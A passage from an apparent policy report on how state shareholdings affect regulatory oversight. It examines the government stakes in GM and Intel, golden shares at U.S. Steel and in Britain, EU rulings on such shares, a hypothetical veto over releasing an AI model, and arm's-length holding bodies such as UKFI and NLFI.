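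These principles were a policy, and no shareholder could have enforced them in court. They also took effect after the administration had made some of the most important decisions. It had forced out GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March 2009 and recruited a new chairman.

The Treasury seems to have largely kept its word, but its promises did not bind Congress. In June 2009 Congressman Barney Frank called GM's new chief executive about a parts warehouse in Massachusetts that the company planned to close, and GM kept it open for another 14 months. In December Congress passed a law giving a right to arbitration to car dealers that GM and Chrysler were dropping, and in March 2010 GM offered to take back 661 of its dealers. Congress could have passed such a law even if the state had owned no part of either company, but GM had just taken about $50 billion of public money and could not easily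 refuse a congressman's request.

The Treasury's record on selling was better. It sold its first large block at $33 a share when GM returned to the stock market in November 2010. In December 2012 GM bought back 200 million shares at $27.50, and the Treasury said it would sell the rest within 12 to 15 months. It finished in December 2013, using trading plans written in advance, which left officials less room to sell just before bad news. The Treasury recovered about $39 billion of the roughly $49.5 billion it had put in, accepting a loss of more than $10 billion rather than holding on in the hope of a better price.

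### What the government bought at Intel

The Intel deal is the largest American test of a voting pledge. The chip maker had already won the money through government grants. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to release it in exchange for stock, on terms that Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, describes in detail:

| Part of the deal | Terms |
|---|---|
| Money | $5.695 billion of earlier grants, paid sooner, and $3.175 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence |
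| Shares | Up to 433.3 million: 274.6 million for the earlier grants and 158.7 million in escrow, meaning that a third party holds them until the Secure Enclave money is paid |
| Price | $20.74 a share for the first group and $20.00 for the second, or $20.47 on average |
| Warrants | A right to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20.00, only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business |
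| Votes | With the board, apart from three exceptions |
| Selling | No transfers for one year, then only through broadly syndicated offerings |
| End date | None for the shares; the warrants expire after five years |

In a press release quoted in Ars Technica's *Intel details everything that could go wrong*, Intel described the stake as "passive ownership" with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The two financial devices attached to the shares complicate that description.

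If Intel sold most of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, the government could use its warrants to buy Intel shares at $20. At a market price of $59.70, it would gain $39.70 a share, or about $9.5 billion in total. The new shares would dilute everyone else's holdings, making a sale expensive for Intel's other shareholders, so the government can discourage a sale without voting. But a sale might need approval from competition or national-security officials, and the government would then have a large financial reason to grant it.

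The escrowed shares create an odder conflict. Each time Intel receives Secure Enclave money, the government gets one of these shares for every $20 it pays. If the programme ends before Intel has received all the money, half of the remaining escrowed shares go to the government for nothing and the government forfeits the other half. For each escrowed share, the government therefore either pays $20 for a whole share or gets half a share free. The two outcomes are worth the same to it when:

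P − $20 = P ÷ 2, so P = $40

At about $25, the share price when the parties made the deal, the government would gain $5 from a payment and $12.50 from a failure. At $59.70 it gains $39.70 from a payment and $29.85 from a failure. This calculation ignores the value of the chips and any effect on Intel's share price. On these figures, the government profits more from failure when the shares are below $40 and more from success when they are above it. Its officials judge whether Intel has met the programme's conditions, and no limit on its voting would remove its financial interest in their decision.

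Some critics thought the government had asked for too little. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dated 3 September 2025, a senator objected that Intel had received billions with no conditions or safeguards to benefit workers and taxpayers (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). A state that gives up its votes can still serve some of a deal's public purposes by attaching such conditions to its money, as the government did with the foundry warrants.

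### Three exceptions to the pledge

The Commerce Department must vote for the board's candidates and proposals and against anything the board does not recommend, unless the law forbids it. It can vote as it likes in three situations:

1. The vote concerns an action that would break the purchase agreement or the warrants.
2. The vote seeks to end Intel's relationship with the US government or otherwise seriously harm it.
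3. The vote would seriously harm Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrants.

The first and third exceptions mostly protect the contract. The second could cover much more, because Intel's relationship with the government includes grants, defence work and export licences. A proposal to challenge an export rule in court or to merge with a foreign company might qualify. The pledge therefore binds the government on routine business but not when its own interests are most at stake.

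Enforcing the pledge could also be difficult. Intel warned investors that enforcement against a government is "inherently uncertain" because of the government's legal defences. Commerce can also change the agreement unilaterally to comply with future federal laws, so Congress could tighten or loosen the limit on the state's votes.

### How a pledge helps the board

A voting pledge strengthens a firm's existing directors against its other shareholders. Suppose a company has 100 shares and the state owns 10. Shareholders cast 70 votes on a proposal that the board opposes, and 10 of these are the state's, which it has pledged to the board. The challenger needs more than half of the 70 votes, so more than 35, and all of them must come from the other 60:

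35 ÷ 60 = 58.3 percent

If the state's shares had no vote, shareholders would cast only 60 votes and the challenger would need more than 30 of them, or 50 percent. The pledge therefore raises the challenger's target by more than eight percentage points. The result depends heavily on what happens to the state's 10 votes:

| Treatment of the state's 10 votes | Total votes cast | Share of the other 60 that the challenger must exceed |
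|---|---|---|
| The shares have no vote | 60 | 50.0% |
| The state splits its votes in the same proportion as other shareholders | 70 | 50.0% |
| A cap allows only 5 votes, which the state casts with the board | 65 | 54.2% |
| The state has pledged all 10 to the board | 70 | 58.3% |
| An exception applies and the state backs the challenger | 70 | 41.7% |

The pledge matters more when turnout is low, because the state always votes. If shareholders cast only 50 votes, including the state's 10, the challenger needs more than 25 of the other 40, or more than 62.5 percent of them.

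The last row shows why the exceptions matter. When one applies, the state can lower the challenger's target from 58.3 percent to 41.7 percent by changing sides. Directors who know this have a reason to keep the government happy even while its votes are formally theirs. When no exception applies, the pledge can work against the state's own regulators. If shareholders in a firm with similar terms asked it to publish its safety tests and the board objected, the state would have to vote against publication, even if its regulators wanted to see the tests.

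Casting the state's votes in the same proportion as other shareholders' votes avoids both problems. The Treasury agreed to do this at Citigroup in 2009 on every matter except core ones such as the election of directors. If the exceptions are narrow, this is the closest a holder of ordinary shares can come to having no vote.

Intel's actual figures are slightly less favourable to the board than those in the example. Intel (2026) reported 5,044 million shares outstanding on 17 July 2026. The government's full 433.3 million shares would be at most about 8.6 percent of that total, down from 9.9 percent in the original deal. Intel planned a further share sale in August.

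### The Paisner lawsuit

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, makes the pledge part of his case against the company's directors and the Commerce Department. In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) argues that the board could have issued non-voting stock or otherwise neutralised the government's votes, but instead "grabbed the voting power for itself". He is suing on Intel's behalf, in what is called a derivative action, and wants the court to cancel the government's shares.

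More broadly, he claims that no law allowed the government to demand the stock and that the board gave in to threats. On 7 August 2025, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over alleged conflicts of interest. Tan met Trump on 11 August, and the board approved the deal on 22 August. According to court documents that Stan describes, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. According to the board's minutes, the directors found the financial terms unattractive.

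Intel's lawyers deny that the board surrendered, arguing that it negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. According to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), the Justice Department, which represents Commerce, argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, a former Pentagon official disagrees and welcomes the lawsuit, but still thinks government shareholdings could be useful under clear rules from Congress.

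Paisner filed the case in Delaware's Court of Chancery on 5 March 2026. The Commerce Department moved it to the federal district court in Delaware on 10 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The judge is Richard Andrews, and the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists two motions to dismiss from 21 May, one by Intel and its directors and one by Lutnick and the department. If Andrews rejects the motions after the hearing on 10 December, the case will continue, but the government will keep its shares in the meantime. A final ruling for Paisner could end the government's holding without a sale.

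Whatever the court decides, the documents are useful evidence of the government's influence over Intel. The government owned no Intel shares when it pressed for the deal, but it controlled grants that the company was counting on. The lawyer also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side with customers. Making the resulting shares non-voting does not reduce that influence.

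### Which channels stay open

Limits on voting address only one of the five ways ownership can distort oversight, the use of votes. Shares that can never vote prevent this completely, while shares that gain votes after a specified event prevent it only until that event. A cap on voting power reduces the shareholder's influence but doesn't eliminate it. A pledge to vote as the board directs gives the board control of the votes, except where the contract returns that control to the shareholder.

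Limits on how a state votes its shares leave its financial interest intact, and at Intel that interest has been very large. *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that value in April. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) valued the 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion at Intel's record close on 22 June and about $24 billion on 6 November. Intel fell from a close of $63.06 on 3 December to $59.70 by the middle of the next day, according to *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (International Business Times, 2026). At the lower price, the holding is worth about $25.9 billion, nearly three times its cost, and a ruling that reduced Intel's value by 4 percent would cost the state about $1 billion.

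The president has talked about this gain often. On 18 June 2026 he announced on social media that Intel would make chips with Apple, and said the government's stake was worth $60 billion. CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple* reported that the shares rose $12.72 shortly after trading opened, although Intel declined to comment on any agreement. The rise added about $5.5 billion to the value of the government's full holding. An official considering a costly decision about Intel that week would have known how much the president cared about the share price, and a limit on the government's votes would not have changed that.

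The government also receives information from Intel that it has no contractual right to. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that in August 2026 Tan called Commerce Secretary Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion sale of new shares, and that Lutnick approved of the idea. The call may have been ordinary, since companies often consult a large investor before such a sale, but the government still learned of a major decision before the market did.

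The call also shows why a shared superior remains a problem. Lutnick's department both owns the shares and licenses chip exports. Intel made 76 percent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, so its chief executive has a strong reason to seek Lutnick's approval whether or not the government can vote its shares. Lutnick also has a reason to want the investment to succeed.

The limits on selling do a little more to restrict the timing of a sale. The one-year ban kept the government from selling near the June peak. Since the ban ended in late August 2026, the government has been able to sell the shares it has received, but only through a broadly syndicated offering, in which a group of banks sells to many investors. This rule prevents a private sale to one favoured buyer and makes the date of any sale public, so outsiders can check whether Commerce delayed an unwelcome ruling until after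 the sale. But the government doesn't have to sell at all, and officials can still choose when to do so.

The pledge gives Intel's directors a reason to hope the government keeps its shares. It covers only shares that Commerce holds, so when the government sells, the directors lose a large block of votes that is almost always on their side, and the new owners could vote against them.

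## Golden shares: vetoes without a financial stake

A golden share lets its holder block certain decisions but gives it almost none of the firm's profits, the reverse of a non-voting share. In the earlier example, a safety order cost a part-owning state $2 billion. If that state had held just a golden share, it would have lost only some tax revenue.

A golden share removes most of the state's financial motive to go easy on a firm. It usually also removes the motive to delay a ruling until after a sale, because the state has nothing to sell. But one superior can still control both the veto and the regulator, and a golden share gives the state more control than most minority shareholders have.

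### What the government can veto at U.S. Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the takeover in January 2025, citing national security, but President Trump allowed it that June after the companies accepted a security agreement. The terms included giving the government a single "Class G" share. According to a memo from the law firm Cravath, the government cannot sell this share and receives no economic benefit from it. The holder can appoint one director, and the company needs the holder's written consent for certain decisions.

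*Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a Harvard Law Review article that supports the arrangement, notes that the share lasts forever. Several of the vetoes do not, according to Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) and the news site Newsio (2025):

| Decision that needs consent | When the limit ends |
|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant in Illinois | 18 June 2027 |
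| Reducing or delaying $10.8 billion of investment | The investment plan runs to 2028 |
| Cutting employees' base pay | 2030 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | 18 June 2035 |
| Moving the headquarters, moving jobs abroad or buying American competitors | No date stated |

U.S. Steel can still idle a plant temporarily. Other terms cover everyday business. For example, the company may not cut its spot prices below 85 percent of a six-month average, and it needs a good reason to change where it buys raw materials.

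The penalties for ignoring the veto are severe. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* quotes a charter clause that makes any action without the required consent "null and void". The White House's June 2025 order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, permits the takeover only while the companies comply with the agreement, so a serious breach could put Nippon's ownership at risk.

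### Who holds the veto

US Steel's charter gives the power of consent to Donald Trump by name, or to someone he chooses, while he is president. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) reports that under any other president the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The charter's wording does not support the White House's statement that the share belonged to whoever was president.

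In his *Letter of November 20, 2025* to the company, Trump chose William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, to exercise the vetoes. Kimmitt's agency also investigates whether foreign producers sell steel in the United States at unfairly low prices, and U.S. Steel often files complaints about such sales. He can therefore press the company to keep a plant open while overseeing a ruling that would help pay for it. Trump's pick for the board seat was David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, which works to attract investment. The government acts as both promoter and overseer even though it has no money in U.S. Steel.

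### Granite City and the steelworkers' contract

The day after the takeover closed, Nippon's chief executive, Eiji Hashimoto, said the golden share would not block any management action the company thought appropriate, according to Reuters' *Nippon Steel CEO sees no risk to management plans* (2025). Three months later, U.S. Steel announced it would close its Granite City steelworks, where 800 people worked, and the White House stopped the closure. In December 2025 the company decided to restart an idle blast furnace there. The Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel’s Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026) points out that Nippon had not publicly considered this investment at the time of the takeover, and that spending on old plants may leave less for newer technology.

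The government's golden share in U.S. Steel exposed it to none of the cost of keeping the plant open, whereas a 10% ownership stake would have exposed it to about a tenth. Having no financial interest gives a state less reason to be lenient with a firm, but also less reason to consider the cost of its demands.

The veto then became a factor in pay talks. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), said it gave the union leverage on issues that are normally hard to negotiate, such as moving jobs overseas. He called it "a wild card" under a president who is not reliably pro-union. The veto does not stop the company from moving work to its non-union American plants, which was one of the union's main fears about the takeover. In *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* (2026), Noah argued that the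 share put Trump in a difficult position.

The two sides reached a tentative contract in November 2026. It covers more than 10,000 workers and includes $4.5 billion of investment at unionised sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). It is unclear how much the veto affected the deal. But the veto, which the government justified on national security grounds, had given a president possible influence over a wage negotiation just before an election.

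### British special shares

Britain has used golden shares, which it calls special shares, since the privatisations of the 1980s. It still holds them in three large defence companies. Each has a face value of £1, and the government can give it up at any time by having the company redeem it for that sum.

At BAE Systems, which makes fighter aircraft and submarines, the golden share protects rules in the company's constitution that no foreign investor may control more than 15 percent of the votes and that most directors and the chief executive must be British. Rolls-Royce, which builds the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines, has a similar limit on foreign shareholders, and its golden share also protects against the sale of important parts of the business.

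The golden share in QinetiQ, a defence research company that the Ministry of Defence once owned, goes further by letting the defence secretary veto any contract or activity they consider contrary to Britain's defence or security interests. It also supports the internal firewalls that keep QinetiQ's advice to the ministry separate from its sales.

The BAE and Rolls-Royce shares mostly control who may own and run the companies, and give ministers little say over ordinary operations. BAE's special share gave ministers no power to stop the company from ending shipbuilding in Portsmouth in 2014. Trump's veto at U.S. Steel covers that kind of decision. A narrow veto leaves ministers fewer chances to ask for favours, which is a good reason to prefer the British design, although QinetiQ's share shows that Britain has not always followed it.

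### Why Europe's top court struck down golden shares

From 2000 onwards, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against golden shares and similar powers in several countries, including Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain. EU law protects the free movement of capital, and a government veto can deter investors from other member states. A government may still keep a veto to protect something like energy supplies, but the veto must go no further than that purpose requires. Investors must be able to tell in advance when the government would use it, and the government must give reasons that a court can check.

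On 4 June 2002, the European Court of Justice ruled against a French decree that required investors to get a minister's approval before their holdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the capital or votes. The court accepted that France could protect its oil supplies in a crisis, but found that the decree went further than necessary because it did not specify when the minister would refuse approval.

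Belgium won its case. Its ministers could oppose the sale or change of use of important gas pipelines, along with some management decisions, but only if these threatened the country's energy policy. The companies did not need prior approval. A minister who objected had to do so within strict time limits and give formal reasons, and the companies could challenge the objection in court.

In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain's special share in BAA, the airport operator. The arrangement capped any investor's votes at 15 percent and let ministers block the sale of certain airports. Britain argued that these were ordinary company rules that private shareholders might agree among themselves. The court disagreed because the state had created the restrictions. In 2006 it also ruled against the Dutch state's special share in the postal company TPG. The Netherlands could protect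 a universal postal service, but its vetoes reached well beyond that service, and it did not have to give reasons for using them.

The British defence shares survived, probably because the EU treaties let members protect essential security interests connected with arms production.

### The case for a veto in safety oversight, and against it

For safety purposes, a veto has three advantages over equity. It can block a dangerous decision before it takes effect, it can be limited to the decisions that matter, and it costs the public nothing to buy. *Tools of Statecraft* adds that a golden share is more flexible than an ordinary security agreement, which usually sets fixed prohibitions. With a golden share, the firm can try to persuade the government to allow a particular action, and the government can respond to new threats without rewriting the agreement.

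But this flexibility also lets the government use the veto for purposes unrelated to national security. Heifetz (2025), in the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *The Nippon-U.S. Steel Deal, a Golden Share, and Magic Beans*, calls it unprecedented to impose such measures on a foreign takeover. The limit on price cuts, for example, may protect other steelmakers from a price war, but it is hard to see how it makes the country safer.

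A veto holder can also avoid much of the procedure that binds a regulator. An American agency that wants to restrict a product normally needs legal authority, must explain its decision, and may have to defend it in court. The full U.S. Steel agreement is secret, and the parties have not published any terms setting out when the president must consent. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which covers foreign takeovers, also bars courts from reviewing the president's finding that a deal threatens national security. In *Ralls* (2014), a federal appeals court held that companies still have a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but *Tools of Statecraft* concludes that a challenge to the U.S. Steel share would probably fail.

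The article treats this as legally sound and stresses that the government can obtain such a share only if the company agrees. That is true, but Nippon would have lost a takeover worth nearly $15 billion if it had refused. The U.S. Steel share would probably fail Europe's three tests because some of its vetoes go beyond any clear security purpose, it has no published criteria for consent, and courts can review very little of it.

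### A hypothetical veto over an AI model

Suppose a government holds a golden share in an AI developer, and the developer needs the government's written consent to release any model above a certain level of capability. The developer wants to release a new model on 1 March. The oversight body's tests suggest that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and its testers want another month to check.

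A golden share probably works best when the oversight body holds the veto, because the body can then wait for the results. The state has no financial stake, so the delay does not reduce the value of any public investment.

Now suppose a minister holds the veto instead, and each day of delay costs the developer $50 million:

30 × $50 million = $1.5 billion

To avoid the delay, the developer would give up almost anything worth less to it than $1.5 billion. The minister could ask for a data centre in a marginal constituency, cheaper software for the army or friendlier chatbot answers about the government. If the developer agrees, the minister may consent before the testers have finished. The veto then weakens oversight even though the state has no financial stake. A minister could also hold back a safe model until the developer gives in.

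The European tests suggest limiting the veto to named dangers with published thresholds. The oversight body could hold the veto, give written reasons within 30 days, and defend them in court. With these changes, the veto would closely resemble a licence, but a licensing law would cover every developer, while a golden share covers only one. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model, the state would have delayed the first firm but prevented very little harm.

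Enforcement would also be weaker than at U.S. Steel. A court can treat an unauthorised merger as void but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. And a veto over release would not cover a dangerous model that the developer used only internally. A golden share therefore makes most sense as a stopgap for a government that already has bargaining power over a developer but has not yet passed a licensing law.

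### Ending a right that nobody can buy

A state can leave an ordinary investment by selling its shares, and its treasury has a reason to want the money. A golden share has no market price. At BAE the government would get £1 for giving it up, so nobody in government has a financial reason to end it. The state could charge the firm to give up the share, but then it would be selling an exemption from oversight. The share's terms therefore need to specify how the right ends.

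The simplest way to end a golden share is to give it an expiry date. When Britain privatised the 12 regional electricity companies of England and Wales in 1990, it kept special shares that protected them from takeover until 31 March 1995. The shares lapsed on time, and by the end of 1997 other companies had bought 11 of the 12, which shows how quickly firms and investors can act once a veto ends. U.S. Steel could lawfully try again to close its Granite City plant as soon as the U.S. government's veto over the closure lapses in June 2027.

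An expiry date sets only the latest point at which a golden share can end. Britain's special share in the carmaker Jaguar was due to last until the end of 1990, but ministers gave it up in October 1989, which cleared the way for Ford to buy the company. Even with an expiry date, ministers who can waive a veto early can use that power to favour a particular buyer.

A trigger ends the veto when a specified event happens. For the AI developer, a sensible trigger would be the start of a licensing law that covers all developers, because the veto would then serve little purpose. Someone other than the veto holder should decide whether the trigger has occurred. The veto also needs a final expiry date in case the legislature never passes the law.

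The third method makes the veto lapse after, say, three years unless the legislature renews it. Ministers would then have to explain in public how they had used it, and legislators could remove powers that no longer served safety. The U.S. Steel golden share has no such requirement, though the INVEST Act, one of the bills before Congress on government stakes, also covers golden shares. A deadlocked legislature could let a useful veto lapse, and a developer with a risky model might wait for it to expire. Holding the vote a year before the veto expires would give legislators time to replace it with a licensing law.

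## Holding bodies at arm's length from ministers

A state that wants to keep ordinary shares, with their votes and profits, can still take them out of its ministers' hands. It can give them to a holding body, a separate legal entity that owns the state's shares and manages them under a published mandate. Professional investors then deal with the firm, and ministers are supposed to stay away. Five features determine how much distance this creates:

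1. its legal form, meaning whether it is a company or foundation of its own or just a team inside a ministry
2. who appoints and dismisses its board
3. the aims in its written mandate
4. who may give it orders, and about what
5. what it may tell the ministry about the firm

Legal form is the easiest of these to check but probably matters least. A minister who can dismiss the board at will has almost as much control over a separate company as over a department.

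### UK Financial Investments

In November 2008, weeks after the British government rescued RBS and Lloyds, the Treasury set up UK Financial Investments (UKFI), a company to manage its shares in the banks. A published framework document required UKFI to protect and create value for taxpayers while taking financial stability and competition into account. UKFI was to act like any large investor and leave daily business to the banks' boards. The Treasury kept the final decision on sales and, as UKFI's only shareholder, could replace its directors.

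UKFI's first chief executive, John Kingman, came from a senior post at the Treasury. Its first chairman, Philip Hampton, left within months to become chairman of RBS. Both were well qualified, but a body's formal independence means less when its leaders and the people they deal with are former colleagues.

In 2015 ministers announced a larger company, UK Government Investments (UKGI), which the Treasury also owns. UKFI's staff and operations moved there on 31 March 2018, according to UKGI. UKGI's mandate, as given in its *Report on UK Government Investments*, is that the state should not be "a permanent investor" in businesses it has no policy reason to keep, and that UKGI should sell them in an orderly way. The same wording would not limit how long the state could hold a stake in a chip maker or an AI developer, because a minister could always find a policy reason to keep it.

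The 2024 framework document between the Treasury and UKGI does not convey any legal powers or responsibilities (UKGI, 2024). A chancellor who ignored it would face questions in Parliament but probably no legal challenge.

### How Britain sold its banks

The government put £45.5 billion into RBS, which renamed itself NatWest in 2020. Its stake peaked at 84.4 percent, including the non-voting B shares. The government's account of the sale, *Government completes exit from NatWest*, lists three methods:

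| Method | Dates | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Three placings with large investors | 2015, 2018 and 2021 | £5.7 billion |
| Five buybacks by the bank | March 2021 to November 2024 | £5.8 billion |
| Trading plan | 2021 to 30 May 2025 | £13.2 billion |

In a placing, investment banks sell a block of shares within hours, usually at a discount. In these buybacks, NatWest instead bought its own shares directly from the government. A British bank needs its regulator's permission to buy back shares, because a buyback reduces the capital that protects depositors. Each of the five buybacks therefore depended on a regulator's decision, and each raised at least £1 billion for the government.

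The trading plan did the most to limit the government's control over timing. The Treasury set the terms in advance, as the US Treasury had for its General Motors shares, and an investment bank then decided how many shares to sell each day. Ministers still chose when to start the plan and whether to extend it, and they made the other large decisions about the sale. For example, one government planned to offer NatWest shares to the public, and the next cancelled the offer in 2024 because the discount needed to attract small investors could have cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

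Including dividends and fees, the government got back about £35 billion, £10.5 billion less than it put in. It paid an average of 502p a share, according to Scottish Financial News' *RBS-owner NatWest returns to full private ownership*, and got only 330p in the first placing.

The government did better with Lloyds. It paid about £20 billion for a 43 percent stake, according to City AM's *Natwest returns to private ownership*, and sold the last of it in 2017. FStech's *UK government completes exit from NatWest after 17-year bailout* (2025) puts the gain at £900 million on £20.3 billion. That 4.4 percent return over more than eight years probably did not cover the interest on the money. UKFI managed both stakes under the same mandate, so the condition of the banks explains more of the difference in results than the holding body does.

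The government had no deadline for selling its RBS shares, unlike the forced sale of the bank's branches, for which the European Commission set one. After the 2015 placing, the government sold nothing for almost three years. One obstacle was a US Justice Department investigation into mortgage securities that RBS had sold before the crisis. In May 2018 RBS agreed to pay $4.9 billion, and the government sold its next block of shares in June. It owned about 70 percent of the bank, so its share of the penalty was roughly $3.4 billion. The British government could not soften or delay an American ruling, so it waited, and buyers knew the size of the penalty before they bought. If a British agency had been running the investigation, the Treasury would have had a financial reason to try to influence it.

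### Bonuses, lending and a chief executive's departure

Pay was the first issue on which UKFI did not operate at arm's length from ministers. In late 2009 the Treasury made its approval of RBS's bonus pool a condition of further support, and the bank's directors indicated that they might resign if the Treasury refused. In January 2012 RBS awarded its chief executive, Stephen Hester, shares worth £963,000. He gave them up within days, after the opposition planned a vote in Parliament. UKFI had not blocked the award, and no shareholders' meeting had rejected it.

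UKFI did sometimes use its votes. In April 2014 it told RBS that it would oppose a plan to pay bonuses of up to twice an employee's salary, and RBS dropped the plan. An ordinary investor might have done the same at a bank that was still losing money, so it is hard to tell whether UKFI was following its mandate or the chancellor's wishes.

Ministers largely bypassed UKFI on lending. In 2009 RBS promised the Treasury it would lend an extra £25 billion over the following year, and Lloyds promised £14 billion. The government wanted credit to reach households and small firms, while supervisors wanted the same banks to become safer. Selling the state's shares would not have ended this kind of pressure, because ministers also pressed banks in which the state had no shares. Barclays and HSBC joined the state-backed banks in a 2011 agreement on lending targets, known as Project Merlin.

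In July 2023, when the state held about 39 percent of NatWest, the politician Nigel Farage complained that the group's private bank, Coutts, had closed his accounts partly because of his views. NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, admitted that she had been the source of an inaccurate BBC report about him. On 25 July the board said it had full confidence in her. That evening the press reported serious concerns in Downing Street and the Treasury, and she had resigned by the early hours of the next day.

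Discussing a customer's affairs with a journalist is a serious lapse, and Rose might have had to leave a fully private bank too. It is more telling that the board reversed its decision within hours, without a shareholder vote and before any regulator had finished an inquiry. The Financial Conduct Authority is partly responsible for judging whether a senior banker is fit for the job, but ministers had in effect made that judgement first.

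Ministers were not trying to raise the value of the state's shares in any of these cases. Extra loans to weak borrowers and limits on bonuses could well have lowered it. UKFI's instruction to create value gave it a reason to resist, but it usually had less influence than a chancellor backed by an angry public.

### How regulators treated the state's banks

Political pressure on the banks did not necessarily make their regulators lenient. In June 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, found that five British lenders were £27.1 billion short of capital. RBS was short by £13.6 billion and Lloyds by £8.6 billion, so the two banks that the state partly owned accounted for 82 percent of the shortfall. Vince Cable, the business secretary, complained that a "capital Taliban" at the Bank of England was holding back lending.

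RBS and Lloyds were also in worse condition than most of their rivals, so these figures cannot show that the supervisor treated every bank alike. They are still hard to reconcile with a supervisor that was protecting the government's investment. The Bank of England's considerable legal independence probably did more to protect the decision than UKFI did.

Fines are a weaker test of whether a regulator will act against a firm the state partly owns, because the state gains from them. In 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority prosecuted NatWest over failures to prevent money laundering, and a court fined the bank £264.8 million. The state owned just over half of NatWest, so as a shareholder it bore just over half of the fine, but the government received the whole amount, a net gain of more than £100 million. A harder test is an order that costs the firm money and brings the government none, such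 as a demand for more capital or a delay to an unsafe product.

### The Dutch foundation that issues receipts

The Netherlands tried to write more of the separation from ministers into law. The state took over the Dutch parts of the bank ABN AMRO in 2008, in a rescue that cost nearly €27 billion, according to DutchNews.nl (2025). In 2011 it transferred its shares to a foundation called NLFI. The foundation owns the shares and casts the votes, while the state holds receipts that entitle it to the dividends and sale proceeds. The state lacks a receipt holder's usual right to attend and speak at shareholders' meetings.

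The memorandum to the Dutch bill *Wet stichting administratiekantoor beheer financiële instellingen*, published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer), gives the reasons for keeping the state's stakes in financial firms at arm's length from the minister. The finance minister had become a shareholder in some of these firms while remaining responsible for policy on the whole financial market. The government wanted to separate the two roles more visibly, keep politics out of the banks and show that it meant to sell its stakes. The memorandum describes the arrangement as a temporary exception to the Dutch tradition of managing state shareholdings directly under a minister.

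The bill left the minister with a good deal of control:

| Feature | UKFI | NLFI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Company owned by the Treasury | Foundation with a task set by statute |
| Control of the board | Treasury, as sole shareholder | Finance minister appoints and dismisses members |
| Main aim | Value for taxpayers, with regard to stability and competition | A financially sound and lasting sale, with regard to the banks, stability and competition |
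| Orders | Treasury decides on sales | Minister decides on sales, must consent to weighty decisions and can dictate the vote on them |
| Information | Treasury officials sat on its board | Minister can demand whatever the job reasonably requires |

The memorandum classes decisions about pay as weighty, along with those that substantially affect the state's control, risk or capital. Dutch ministers therefore have explicit legal power over bonuses, whereas British ministers mostly relied on pressure. Dutch ministers have also used their power over sales to influence pay. When ABN AMRO's executives received pay rises of €100,000 each in 2015, the finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, postponed the bank's stock-market listing until the outcry had passed, and the executives gave up the money.

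NLFI was a small operation, planned with a board of three part-time members and a staff of ten to twelve. The government expected it to cost only about €500,000 a year more than keeping the work inside the ministry, and the banks paid most of the total. But the staff would come from the ministry unit that already managed the shares, so the same officials would be doing the same work under a new board.

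The Dutch design works best on the timing of sales. The minister sets the strategy but can give NLFI a power of attorney to carry it out, partly, according to the memorandum, to keep the sale independent of other government plans that might move the share price. NLFI has since sold through four trading plans. In the latest, between September 2025 and 22 July 2026, the investment bank UBS sold 80,667,017 receipts for about €2.46 billion, an average of €30.48 each. NLFI (2026) puts the remaining stake at 20.5 percent. At that average price, the stake would be worth about €5 billion, so a ruling that cut ABN AMRO's value by 4 percent would cost the state about €200 million.

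NLFI's powers over ABN AMRO shrink as it sells its shares. According to the bank, NLFI lost several approval rights, including one over new share issues, once its stake fell below a third in 2025. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch state to cut ABN Amro stake to around 20%* (2025) adds that the bank no longer has to consult NLFI on takeovers or the sale of businesses. This kind of exit clause is useful because no official has to decide to give up the powers.

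Information still reaches the minister. Before ABN AMRO announced its annual results on 11 February 2026, ministry officials wrote a memo about a planned share buyback, later published in redacted form as Ministerie van Financiën's *Aandeleninkoopprogramma ABN AMRO februari 2026* (2026). They marked the memo as price-sensitive and asked the minister to decide whether NLFI should take part. The minister agreed, and Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de minister van Financiën* (2026) informed parliament of this on 27 March. This was lawful, but the person who makes policy for all Dutch banks also receives confidential information about one of them.

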